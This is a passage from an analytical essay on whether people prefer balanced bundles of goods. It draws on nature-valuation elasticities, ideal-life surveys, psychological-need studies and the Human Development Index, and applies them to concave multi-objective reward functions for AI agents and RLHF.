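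A lottery between two options is also different from a mixture of them. Experiments have often found that people choose to randomise between two lotteries, which could mean they like mixtures. Adeney (2026) tested this explanation in *Motivating Mixtures* and found that less than 15 per cent of observations fitted convex preferences. That result doesn't contradict the experiment with drinks and snacks, because tossing a coin between eight drinks and eight snacks never gives anyone four of each.

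### What people would pay for nature

Environmental economists estimate how easily ordinary consumption can replace nature. If people simply added the value of the two together, economic growth could always make up for lost forests and wildlife at the same rate. With a lower σ, each further loss of nature takes more consumption to offset than the last.

Nobody sells clean air or biodiversity by the unit, so researchers use contingent valuation surveys, which ask people how much they would pay for an environmental improvement. They then compare the answers of richer and poorer people. Suppose well-being is a CES function of consumption C and nature E, with weight α on consumption. The amount of consumption that a person would give up for one more unit of nature is:

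((1 − α)/α) × (C/E)^(1/σ)

If nature stays the same and consumption rises by 1 per cent, willingness to pay for a small improvement in nature rises by about 1/σ per cent. The income elasticity of willingness to pay is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 per cent, so under these assumptions σ is 1 divided by the income elasticity. For a household that would pay $100 for a small improvement, the table shows what it would pay if its income doubled.

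| σ | Income elasticity | Payment after income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (sum) | 0 | $100 |
| 1.7 | 0.59 | $151 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 1 | $200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $400 |

*Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest analysis so far, with 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies in 74 countries. Its main estimate of the income elasticity is 0.59, which gives a σ of 1.70 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22). People therefore seem to want more balance between consumption and nature than a sum would provide, but less than the Nash product would. Some earlier climate models assumed a σ of 0.5, which implies a much stronger need for balance.

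Between 1993 and 2016, average income grew by 1.82 per cent a year while the researchers' index of ecosystem services fell by 1.01 per cent a year. Multiplying the 2.83-point gap by the estimate of 0.59 gives a rise of about 1.7 per cent a year in the value of nature relative to market goods. For forests, whose area has shrunk more slowly, the rise is about 1.3 per cent a year. Drupp and colleagues calculate that including this rise would add 40 per cent to the World Bank's valuation of forests' non-timber benefits.

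The figure of 1.70 is an average of very different results. The σ values in this table are the inverses of the elasticities that Drupp and colleagues report.

| Studies included | Income elasticity | σ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Asia | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Europe | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Water purification and waste treatment | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Spiritual and religious values | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Quarter with the lowest incomes | 0.67 | 1.5 |
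| Quarter with the highest incomes | 1.91 | 0.5 |

The estimate for the highest incomes is imprecise, but if it is roughly right, σ varies with income. Rich people would then want much more balance between consumption and nature than poor people do, and a CES function with a single σ would describe neither group well. The estimates also depend on the statistical controls used. With almost none, the income elasticity falls to 0.38 and σ rises to 2.6.

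Most of this evidence compares different groups of people, often in different countries. To estimate σ from it, researchers have to assume that rich and poor groups have the same underlying tastes and the same supply of nature. If richer places have less nature left, people there may pay more because it is scarce, and researchers would wrongly attribute some of that increase to income. Survey errors could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Drupp and colleagues mention an argument that people anchor their answers on amounts suggested in the survey, which would make the effect of income look too small and σ too large.

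The surveys also ask mostly about modest improvements, so the answers cannot show what people would accept in return for losing all of nature. With equal weights and a σ of 1.7, the CES function values 100 units of consumption and no nature as highly as about 19 units of each. That is absurd if nature includes drinkable water and a survivable climate. One alternative is to add a minimum level of nature that no amount of consumption can replace, which makes σ change as nature approaches that level.

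### What direct estimates add, and what they assume

The elasticity estimates for drinks and snacks, for nature, and for the war dilemma (about 2 on average) all lie between the values implied by the sum and the Nash product. With equal weights, (50, 50) beats (100, 20) only if σ is below about 1.54. All three central estimates are higher, so each would favour (100, 20), though the confidence interval for nature extends below 1.54. These estimates don't automatically apply to health and freedom, but they give little support to the claim that people generally want as much balance as the Nash product requires. The two cases above that resemble the Nash product are Thurstone's single participant and the health index, and for the index the researchers chose a multiplicative formula before estimating its constants.

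Direct estimates measure how much of one good people would give up for another, which experiments that add options to a choice set do not. But the estimates require stronger assumptions about the shape of preferences. They also require that people already have a settled exchange rate between the goods, and people who are unsure what nature is worth to them may work one out only while answering a survey.

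Eyesight and pain have no common unit, and ratings out of 100 don't provide one. The health studies put both on one scale with the standard gamble, which asks what risk a person would take to avoid each problem. Researchers could try the same with freedom or honesty, although many people might refuse to gamble with either. The scores would also reflect people's attitudes to risk. A cautious person would accept only a small risk of death to cure blindness, so blindness would get a high utility even if they would find it very hard to live with.

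## Surveys of ideal lives and studies of well-being

People may say they want a balanced life, choose one when it means giving something up, or be better off with one, and any of these can be true without the others. Someone can praise balance and still take a job that leaves no time for friends, or devote their life to one cause and be miserable. The experiments on products, lives and money tested what people choose. Surveys of ideal lives measure what people say they want, and research on psychological needs examines how balanced lives turn out.

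### How much of a good thing people want

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people how much health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem they would have if they could choose, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions. The second covered 27 countries and regions, with 6,239 participants according to the abstract and 5,650 in the main analysis, which excluded people who failed an attention check.

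In most places, the average ideal was between 70 and 80. More than a third of participants in the first study wanted maximum health, but fewer than one in ten wanted maximum happiness. Their ideal IQ averaged about 123, and their median ideal lifespan was 90 years. When Hornsey and colleagues added a hypothetical pill that gave eternal youth, the median ideal lifespan rose only to 120, and 29 per cent wanted to live forever.

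Wanting a moderate amount of each good, as people in the survey seemed to, is different from wanting a balance between goods. Suppose Ann's ideal is 75 for both health and freedom, and she judges an outcome by how many points it falls short in total. She prefers (75, 30), which is 45 points short, to (50, 50), which is 50 points short. Ben ranks outcomes by the Nash product, health multiplied by freedom, and would take 100 of both if he could. He prefers (50, 50), with a product of 2,500, to (75, 30), with a product of 2,250. In the survey, Ann would choose 75 for each good and Ben would choose 100, even though Ben is the one who wants balance. Respondents chose a level for each good separately and did not have to give up any of one to get more of another, so their answers could not show how they would make that trade.

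Some of the questions did contain a trade-off, though not between the goods on the list. A score of 100 for happiness meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". A person who wants to be able to grieve for a friend would have to answer below 100, even if they never tire of happiness. A score of 100 for health meant being completely healthy, which may be why more people chose 100 for health than for happiness.

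The scale could also have lowered the averages. If everyone's true ideal were 100, the maximum, careless answers could only pull the average down. As in the war dilemma, the average may also match nobody's answer, for instance if half the people answer 100 and half answer 50.

Hornsey and colleagues give three reasons why response habits do not explain their results, but these mostly concern the differences between cultures. They had predicted lower ideals in places influenced by traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism, which they call holistic cultures. The averages were 74 in these places and 80 elsewhere in the first study, and 72 and 78 in the second. First, a regional habit of avoiding the ends of a scale should also have lowered ideals in the Philippines and Indonesia, but ideals there were among the highest. Second, such a habit should have lowered people's ideals for their society,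 but the researchers found no reliable difference in those overall. Third, the differences also appeared in questions about IQ and lifespan, which people answered without a scale.

Only this last point helps much with the general level, and mainly for lifespan. The IQ question came with a diagram that labelled 130 as "above average" and 160 as "exceptionally gifted", which gave respondents a cue to what a sensible answer might be. For lifespan, most people named a number even though the question had no upper limit and explicitly offered "forever".

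The questions about society could provide another check. One was about the ideal level of crime, with 100 meaning none. Few people want a moderate amount of crime, so an average well below 100 on that question would suggest that the scale lowers answers regardless of what people want.

Ideals also vary between countries in other research. *Happiness maximization is a WEIRD way of living* (Krys, 2024) reanalysed two surveys of ideal life satisfaction in 61 countries, which had nearly 20,000 respondents according to Science in Poland's *Not everyone wants to be 'happy', study finds*. It concluded that wanting as much happiness as possible is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Hornsey and colleagues' figures don't fully match this conclusion. The highest ideals in their second study were in Mexico, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia, while Germany,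 France and Sweden were in the lower half. The measures differ, however, since Hornsey and colleagues averaged ideals for five goods and Krys's data cover only life satisfaction.

### Choosing between bundles of well-being

Surveys measure trade-offs more directly when they make people choose between bundles of goods. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) had about 4,600 Americans say which of two bundles of aspects of well-being they preferred. They used the answers to estimate relative marginal utilities, meaning how much a small improvement in one aspect is worth compared with a small improvement in another. The estimates were high for aspects related to family, health, security, values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction.

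These estimates can supply the weights for an index of well-being, but on their own they provide little evidence about curvature. For someone at (50, 50), an extra point of health and an extra point of freedom are worth the same under both the plain sum and the Nash product, so choices between small improvements from there cannot show which rule the person follows. The two rules imply different choices only at unbalanced starting points such as (80, 20), where an extra point of the scarcer good raises the product more than an extra point of the other.

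To detect curvature, researchers would have to offer the same person improvements from several starting points, or compare people who have little freedom with people who have plenty. The second method is easier but has the same weakness as the surveys about nature, because people in different circumstances may also have different tastes.

The weights are also hard to interpret without knowing people's starting points. A high weight on family could mean that Americans care about it more than most things, or that they have too little time for it. In the second case, the marginal utility of family time should fall as they get more of it, and an index that kept the old weight would overrate further gains. Some people also refuse to trade certain values for others at all, so there is no exchange rate to estimate.

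### Whether evenly satisfied needs make people happier

Self-determination theory, an influential theory of motivation, holds that everyone has psychological needs for autonomy (acting by choice), competence (doing things well) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). In 2006, Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec proposed that well-being depends on both how fully and how evenly people satisfy these needs. In their four studies, students who satisfied the three needs more evenly tended to report higher well-being.

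Researchers usually measure balance with a difference score. Kratsiotis, Rivkin and colleagues (2025), in *The sum is larger than its parts*, asked 85 British employees to rate the three needs from 1 to 5 at the end of each working day for two weeks. For each day, they added up the differences between each pair of ratings and subtracted the sum from 7.5, the largest sum in their sample. The table applies this method to made-up ratings.

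| Autonomy, competence, relatedness | Total | Sum of gaps | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 12 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5, 2, 2 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |

A person whose needs are all badly met gets a perfect balance score, so researchers also have to control for the level of each need. The score doesn't depend on the middle rating, because the three gaps always add up to twice the difference between the highest rating and the lowest. If balance has a positive effect in the regression, an extra point on a need counts for more when that need is the lowest and for less when it is the highest.

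Taking that literally can have odd results. Kratsiotis and colleagues estimate that an extra point of autonomy goes with a 0.28-point rise in positive mood when autonomy is the least satisfied need, and with a 0.06-point fall when it is the most satisfied, though the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They reject taking autonomy away from people to make their needs more even, and recommend raising the least satisfied need instead.

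### How a difference score can imitate a balance effect

A positive effect of the balance score may come from satisfying one particular need more, rather than from evenness. In the diary study, relatedness had the lowest average of the three needs, so the balance score rose with relatedness from day to day (a correlation of 0.37) but was almost unrelated to autonomy and competence. When the same need is nearly always the lowest, a higher balance score mostly means that this need is better satisfied, and it is hard to separate the effect of evenness from the effect of that need in a regression.

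Diminishing returns have a similar effect. Suppose well-being is the sum of the square roots of the three ratings. Ratings of 4, 4 and 4 then give 6, while 5, 5 and 2 give 5.89, although both sets total 12 and each need contributes independently of the others. A regression that assumes a constant effect for each need will not capture this curve, so the coefficient on the balance score will reflect part of it. Such a result would still support a concave aggregation function, but it would not show that equality has a benefit of its own.

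Errors in the ratings add to the problem. Fernet, Morin and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological need satisfaction across work and personal life*, point out that difference scores are especially sensitive to such errors, and that adding a difference score to a model that already contains the three needs and their interactions introduces redundancy. If the ratings measure the needs imperfectly, controlling for the ratings removes only part of the needs' influence, and a balance score calculated from the same ratings can pick up some of the rest.

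Fernet and colleagues call the evidence for balance equivocal. One study found lower well-being among adolescents whose needs were unevenly met across school, home, friends and work. But Dysvik, Kuvaas and Gagné (2013) found no benefit of balance for employees' intrinsic motivation once they controlled for total satisfaction.

The diary study found a small benefit from balance. The three needs and the other predictors explained 25.2 per cent of the variation in positive mood, and adding balance raised this to 25.5 per cent. The figure for how energetic people felt in the evening rose from 31.9 to 33.4 per cent. Employees rated their needs and their mood in the same survey, so a good mood may have led them to rate their least satisfied need higher.

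### Separating level from balance

Because of the problems with difference scores, Kratsiotis and colleagues also sorted the days into groups with similar patterns of satisfaction. Four of the five groups were balanced but differed in their overall level of satisfaction. The table compares two of the balanced groups with the unbalanced group, which contained 7 per cent of days.

| Group of days | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Total | Positive mood |
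|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, medium | 3.05 | 2.89 | 2.71 | 8.7 | 2.47 |
| Balanced, fairly high | 3.89 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 11.5 | 2.83 |
| Unbalanced | 4.35 | 4.30 | 2.07 | 10.7 | 2.41 |

On the unbalanced days, people had two more points of total satisfaction than on the medium days, but their mood was no better. This comparison is more persuasive than the regression because it doesn't depend on a difference score. However, relatedness was the low need on all the unbalanced days, so a weighted sum that gave relatedness enough weight would put the three groups in the same order. Mood was less closely correlated with relatedness (0.23) than with autonomy or competence (0.33 and 0.35), which counts against that explanation. Days with high relatedness and low autonomy would settle the question, but the analysis found no such group.

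Other researchers use a bifactor model, which estimates a person's general level of satisfaction and then how far satisfaction of each need lies above or below it. According to Fernet and colleagues, every study with this model has linked the general level to how well people function, and many have found that the deviations matter too. But the balance hypothesis predicts that deviations in either direction do harm, and not every effect of a deviation fits that prediction. If people do better when their relatedness is above their general level, relatedness deserves more weight.

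Fernet and colleagues' study of 1,024 employees examined the balance between work and personal life. People who were highly satisfied with both did well, as any rule for combining the two would predict. Three other groups were satisfied mainly with one or the other, and two of these groups also did very well, which suggests that a good home life can make up for a poor job, or the reverse.

A stricter idea is that nothing can make up for the absence of any one need. *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (Ding and Kuvaas, 2025) tested this with surveys of 550 employees in Germany and 417 in Britain and the United States. The method, necessary condition analysis, plots satisfaction of a need against an outcome and measures the empty corner where people with low satisfaction and a high outcome would be. The larger the corner is as a share of the whole plot, the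 more the need seems to limit the outcome.

The corner took up between 16 and 44 per cent of the plot for vigour at work, depending on the need and the survey, and usually about 10 per cent for life satisfaction. None of the German employees reached the highest level of intrinsic motivation with autonomy or relatedness below 3 out of 5, or competence below 3.5. Ding and Kuvaas suggest that such limits may explain why balanced satisfaction seems to matter.

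These limits resemble a guaranteed floor more than the minimum rule, since people above them can make up for less of one need with more of another. They also have exceptions, and Ding and Kuvaas removed up to three outliers from some analyses. In the British and American survey, removing one person who was evidently content with life despite having little autonomy at work raised the corner for autonomy and life satisfaction from zero to 8 per cent.

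An empty corner doesn't rule out a plain sum either. Suppose well-being is just the average of the three needs, each rated from 1 to 5. Someone with an autonomy of 1 can reach at most (1 + 5 + 5)/3, or 3.67, and the empty corner takes up about 17 per cent of the plot. The corner appears because the scale stops at 5, even though the needs compensate for each other at a constant rate. Several of the corners that Ding and Kuvaas report are no larger than this. Their significance test doesn't help, because it tests only whether the corner could be due to chance.

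### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines scores between 0 and 1 for a country's life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2010, the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. Since then it has been the geometric mean, which ranks countries as an equally weighted Nash product does. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 used to tie with one that scored 0.6 on everything, but now gets only 0.55. The change was meant to keep good results in one area from fully making up for poor results in another.

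The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the change had greatly reduced the value placed on a longer life in poor countries relative to rich ones. A poor country where life expectancy was falling could still improve its score with modest economic growth. The table shows how much extra income per person would offset one lost year of life expectancy in two imaginary countries. It uses the current scales, which run from 20 to 85 years for life expectancy and, logarithmically, from $100 to $75,000 for income.

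| Country | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Income $500, life expectancy 55 | $54 (10.7% of income) | $24 (4.8%) |
| Income $50,000, life expectancy 82 | $5,360 (10.7%) | $5,360 (10.7%) |

The geometric mean halves the value of a year of life in the poor country because it favours balance. That country scores 0.54 for life expectancy and only 0.24 for income, so the formula puts more weight on income. The rich country's two scores are nearly equal, so changing the formula makes almost no difference there.

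Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 index, replied that it measures people's capabilities and does not put a price on their lives. A year of life is worth fewer dollars in a poor country because each dollar does more there. This answers the comparison between $24 and $5,360 well, since the old formula had a similar gap, but it is a weaker answer to the fall from 10.7 to 4.8 per cent of income. That fall comes from multiplying the scores and depends on where the income scale starts. If the scale started at $50 instead of $100, the offsetting amount in the poor country would be $35. Ravallion argued that a different formula could allow imperfect substitution and still avoid most of these trade-offs.

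Neither side based its case on what the public would choose. The closest surveys were about weights. For example, Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire asked development experts how much each part of the index should count. Their answers cannot be used to choose between the two formulas, because arithmetic and geometric means can both use any set of weights. To learn which formula people prefer, researchers would have to ask them to compare whole countries, such as one with long lives and low incomes and another with middling results on both.

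## AI objectives that reward balance

AI researchers who combine several objectives into one reward face much the same choice as the designers of the Human Development Index. Most add up the scores, but some have proposed concave rules, which make a very low score on one objective harder to offset. They defend these rules partly by claiming that people hate losses, that people prefer averages to extremes, or that values deserve the same fairness as people do. A rule can work well even if the claim behind it is false, so the rule and the claim need separate tests.

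### Loss aversion as a design principle

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, proposed a function called SFELLA, for "split-function exp-log loss aversion". The agent transforms its gain or loss x on each objective and adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) for gains, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for losses

Zero should mean no better or worse than doing nothing. For gains, SFELLA ranks outcomes in the same order as adding one point to each gain and then multiplying the results, as in the Nash product. Gains of (2, 2) score 2.20 and gains of (5, 0) score 1.79, so the even outcome ranks higher despite its smaller total.

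The rule for losses is far more curved. The table shows how large a gain on one objective must be to offset a loss on another.

| Loss | Score | Gain needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.72 | 4.6 |
| −2 | −6.39 | 594 |
| −3 | −19.09 | 194 million |

Smith and colleagues justify this shape mainly by loss aversion, which they call an important principle of human behaviour. But loss aversion only means that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. If every point of loss counted double, losses of (−1, −1) and (−2, 0) would tie at −4. Prospect theory's curve for losses bends the opposite way from SFELLA's, with each extra point of loss hurting less than the one before. In the standard version, with the parameters Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. The table applies these formulas to each objective and adds the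 results.

| Outcome | SFELLA | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of (2, 2) | 2.20 | 3.68 |
| Gains of (5, 0) | 1.79 | 4.12 |
| Losses of (−1, −1) | −3.44 | −4.50 |
| Losses of (−2, 0) | −6.39 | −4.14 |

The two functions give different results for both pairs. For gains, they differ only in degree, since prospect theory also has diminishing returns and would favour (2.5, 2.5) over (5, 0). For losses, prospect theory's function is convex while the other is concave, so loss aversion does not justify concavity there.

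Experiments on losses have produced mixed results. Chung and colleagues' participants mostly preferred losing some drinks and some snacks to losing many of just one, which fits SFELLA, but Levav and colleagues found that people often chose an extreme when both attributes were bad. Smith and colleagues also make a better argument, that each further loss of water matters more to an organism's survival than the last. This argument concerns what people need, regardless of how they feel about losses, and it applies only to goods that, like water, matter more with each further loss.

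### Results in gridworlds

Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA in four small grid-based tasks. In each, the agent got a reward for finishing quickly and a small penalty for side effects, such as leaving a dropped bottle on the floor. The researchers judged the agent by a hidden score that penalized side effects much more heavily. A bottle left on the floor lowered the agent's own reward by 1 point and the hidden score by 50.

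The researchers compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with an earlier threshold rule that first keeps side effects within a set limit and only then pursues the task. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and they repeated the experiment 100 times. The table gives the average hidden scores after training. The last column comes from a further test in which they multiplied the side-effect penalty by 100.

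| Task | SFELLA | Threshold rule | Plain sum | Sum with penalty × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 | 43.62 |
| Doors | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 | 40.00 |

SFELLA matched the threshold rule in three tasks and made fewer mistakes while learning them. It failed in Sokoban, where the agent has to move a box out of its way and the quick route pushes the box permanently into a corner. The careful solution scores 40 and the careless one scores −4, so SFELLA's average of 4.36 would result from 19 careful runs and 81 careless ones.

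The results in the last column weaken the case for concavity. A weighted sum with a large enough weight on side effects matched or beat SFELLA in every task except the unbreakable bottles, where it scored 0.02 lower. The plain sum failed because the agent's penalty understated the harm, and a larger weight corrects that without any curvature. SFELLA's advantage is that it did well in three tasks without anyone having to find that weight. But its performance also depends on the scale of the rewards. When the researchers divided the side-effect penalty by 100, SFELLA's score with breakable bottles fell to 7, below the plain sum's 26.

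Another experiment shows that a ceiling on the value of gains can make an agent pass up a large gain that would require only a small sacrifice. The agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. Under an older function called MORE, the value of gains on any objective levels off at a ceiling. When a visit to the gold tile yielded 16 times as much as a visit to the food tile, the MORE agent spent 40 of its last 5,000 steps on the gold tile. The SFELLA agent spent 258 steps there and gave up only a little food and drink to do so.

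### When every action harms something

An agent with a strongly concave objective may do nothing. Suppose an action gains 4 points on one objective and loses 1 on another. A plain sum would value the action at +3, but under SFELLA it scores 1.61 − 1.72 = −0.11. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent stays idle.

The problem grows with the number of objectives. If an action has an independent 5 per cent chance of harming each of 50 objectives, it will harm at least one of them 92 per cent of the time. Smith and colleagues call the result "decision paralysis" and think it may explain some of the threshold rule's poor results during training. An agent carrying two bottles could not put one down, and walking to its destination risked dropping one.

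One proposal is that the agent should ask a human whenever the concave function rules out an action that a plain sum would favor and no other usable plan exists. This seems sensible if such conflicts are rare, but if they are common, the human ends up making the trade-offs that the function was meant to settle.

### Keeping each objective near a target

Roland Pihlakas, one of SFELLA's designers, has since developed a broader research agenda around homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep things like temperature and hydration within a healthy range. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas proposes giving each objective a target and penalizing the squared distance from it:

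U = −Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the current level of objective i, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its weight. An agent told to make 100 paperclips would stop at about 100. For goals with no natural upper limit, such as money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns instead.

Near the end of the post, Pihlakas writes that "humans prefer averages in all objectives to extremes in a few", attributing this observation to economists but citing no study. Economists routinely assume convex preferences, but the evidence for them is weaker than this claim suggests. In Chung and colleagues' experiment with drinks and snacks, for example, more than a third of people did not clearly favour mixtures.

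The formula also combines two separate ideas, moderation (there can be too much of a good thing) and balance between objectives. Hornsey and colleagues' survey of ideal lives supports only moderation. A person whose ideal is 75 for both health and freedom, and who adds up the shortfalls, prefers (75, 30) to (50, 50), because the totals are 45 and 50. Squaring the shortfalls first, which the survey gives no reason to do, changes the totals to 2,025 and 1,250, so the person would prefer (50, 50).

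The argument from biology is stronger for bodily needs than for values such as honesty or freedom. As Pihlakas points out, eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. But it is hard to say what the target for those values should be, or why exceeding it would do harm.

Pihlakas also discusses practical problems. An agent that tried to keep food and drink perfectly balanced at every moment would spend its time running between them. In the gridworld with gold, the MORE agent did something similar, spending more time than the SFELLA agent on the empty tile between resources. An agent may also have a goal it can never reach. With squared penalties, narrowing the gap on that goal from 10 points to 9 is worth 19 times as much as closing another gap from 1 to 0, so the agent can spend nearly all its effort on the goal it can't reach. Pihlakas concludes that the agent will sometimes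 need to abandon a goal, which no formula of this kind provides for by itself.

A related benchmark, *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, uses gridworlds to test whether agents can handle goals with targets and diminishing returns. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms were not well suited to it. This result is about how hard these objectives are to learn and isn't evidence about whether people want them.

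### Combining rewards for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. When developers use separate rewards for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, nearly all methods combine them with a weighted sum.

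*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, by Wang and colleagues, is one of several alternatives proposed in 2024. It converts each reward into the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats a reference answer. Adding these logarithms ranks answers by the product of their probabilities. An answer that equals the reference on both qualities gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while an answer two points better on one quality and two points worse on the other gets 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10. The aim is to find answers that are good in every respect, which makes sense if each quality is a requirement, whether or not people prefer balance in general.

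MaxMin-RLHF, from the same year, applies the minimum rule to groups of people, so training improves results for the group the model serves worst. Zhong and colleagues used the whole CES family, but their method requires retraining the model whenever the developer changes the curvature. *Projection Optimization* (2025) avoids most of this retraining. It defines a target set of acceptable reward combinations and breaks the problem into a series of weighted sums, each of which moves the model towards that set. Once each objective has its own model, combining the models takes almost no further training.

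*Projection Optimization* justifies the CES family with axioms from social choice theory, which studies how to combine different people's preferences, and describes the result as fairness between objectives. Experiments on dividing benefits between people give this approach little support, because much of the appeal of an equal split comes from fairness to the people involved, and an objective such as helpfulness cannot be treated unfairly.

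These methods remain mostly experimental. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, describes both MaxMin-RLHF and the projection method as research formulations, not mainstream practice. Not all critics of the weighted sum favor a concave function. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* recommends hard constraints for the most serious conflicts, so that no amount of helpfulness can justify violating privacy or safety.

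### Averaging before or after the concave function

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a designer has to decide whether to apply the concave function to each answer's rewards or to the average rewards across answers. Suppose three models answer the same question, and the rewards are people's scores for each answer's helpfulness and honesty. The first model's answers always score (50, 50). The second model's answers score (90, 10) half the time and (10, 90) the other half, and the third model's score (90, 90) half the time and (10, 10) the other half. All three models have average rewards of (50, 50).

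| Model's answers | Sum of logarithms, for each answer | Minimum, for each answer | Sum of logarithms, for average rewards | Minimum, for average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (50, 50) | 7.82 | 50 | 7.82 | 50 |
| (90, 10) or (10, 90) | 6.80 | 10 | 7.82 | 50 |
| (90, 90) or (10, 10) | 6.80 | 50 | 7.82 | 50 |

If the designer averages the rewards first, the three models score the same, including the second, whose every answer is either unhelpful or dishonest. If the designer scores each answer first, the logarithms penalize both erratic models. The minimum rule penalizes only the second, because the third model's excellent answers make up for its terrible ones.

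*Projection Optimization* defines the combined reward for a single answer, but its algorithm applies the concave function to average rewards. The difference matters when the objective is justified by what people want. A user who asks one question gets one answer, and in most of the experiments people judged one outcome at a time. If that evidence supports a concave objective, it supports applying the function to each answer. Applying it to average rewards needs a different justification, such as keeping a model from neglecting one quality altogether.

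### How people judge AI answers

People's ratings of AI answers could show how they combine different qualities into an overall judgement. If they add the qualities up, a factual error should lower the rating by the same amount whether the rest of the answer is good or bad. If one bad quality is enough to spoil an answer, the error should lower the rating more when the rest is good.

Direct tests of the two hypotheses seem to be lacking, though suitable data exist. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) asked people to rate correctness and clarity, tick boxes for flaws such as incorrect information, and give an overall rating with a written explanation. One difficulty in testing the hypotheses is that people who like an answer may rate everything about it highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares the qualities people say they value with those they reward, has to remove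 a "common perceived quality" from the ratings before it can isolate particular attributes. Another difficulty is that *HelpSteer3-Preference* tells people what sort of answer deserves each overall rating, so a heavy penalty for one flaw might come from the instructions.

People also disagree about how much each quality matters. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people agreed that one answer was more carefully qualified and the other was more direct, but two preferred the qualified answer overall and five preferred the direct one. A single comparison cannot show whether any of them wanted a balance between the two qualities. Pooling many such votes would not show this either, because a group of people who weight the qualities differently can look on average like one person who wants balance, as in the war dilemma.

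### Middle options and compromise in language models

Some developers use language models in place of human judges, so it matters whether the models choose as people do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested the compromise effect on 501 people and on language models set up to imitate each person based on earlier survey answers. Both groups chose among printers, televisions and phone plans that the researchers had invented for the study, so the models could not have seen them in training. The people showed no compromise effect overall, but those who took longer to respond did, which fits Guo's finding that deliberation contributes to the effect. The models showed the reverse effect, choosing an option less often when the addition of a third made it the middle one. Such models would therefore give a misleading estimate of how much balance people want.

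Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied a commercial model that sorts texts into categories and gives each category a probability. They added a third category and measured the change in the odds between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. Even an unrelated category that received almost no probability typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed them by a factor of up to 1.7. This shows that an AI system's choices can also depend on which options are listed, though the study did not test the compromise effect, because none of the categories was a middle option. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category removed the dependence but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

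Compromising between values differs from choosing the middle of a list. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 two-option moral dilemmas and added to each a compromise and a "reframed" option that changed the nature of the conflict. The table shows how often people and 15 language models chose the compromise. Random choice would select it 25 per cent of the time.

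| | Compromise written by a person | Compromise written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| Language models | 25.9% | 52.1% |

People chose the compromise more often than chance would predict, whether a person or GPT-5 had written it. On average, the models chose it about as often as chance would predict when a person had written it, and twice as often when GPT-5 had. The two sets of compromises belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of this gap, but the gap is much larger for the models than for people. The models seem to have responded more to GPT-5's wording or ideas than to compromise itself. Even the human results are weak evidence of a preference for balance. The writers had to preserve an important aim from each side but could invent a new course of action to do so, and a good one may be better than both original options under any aggregation function.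 People and models also rarely chose either of the new options when advising someone on a safety dilemma.

Other results suggest that language models do not apply a stable aggregation function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about people's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could explain. When Moore and colleagues repeated their health scenarios with GPT-4, it chose the proposal favoured by both the sum and the Nash product less often than people did.

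### Reasons that need no taste for balance

A designer could reject every claim about human preferences and still want a concave objective, partly because AI systems pursue imperfect measures of what people want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent that must do well on several measures will put less pressure on any one of them, though they did not test this.

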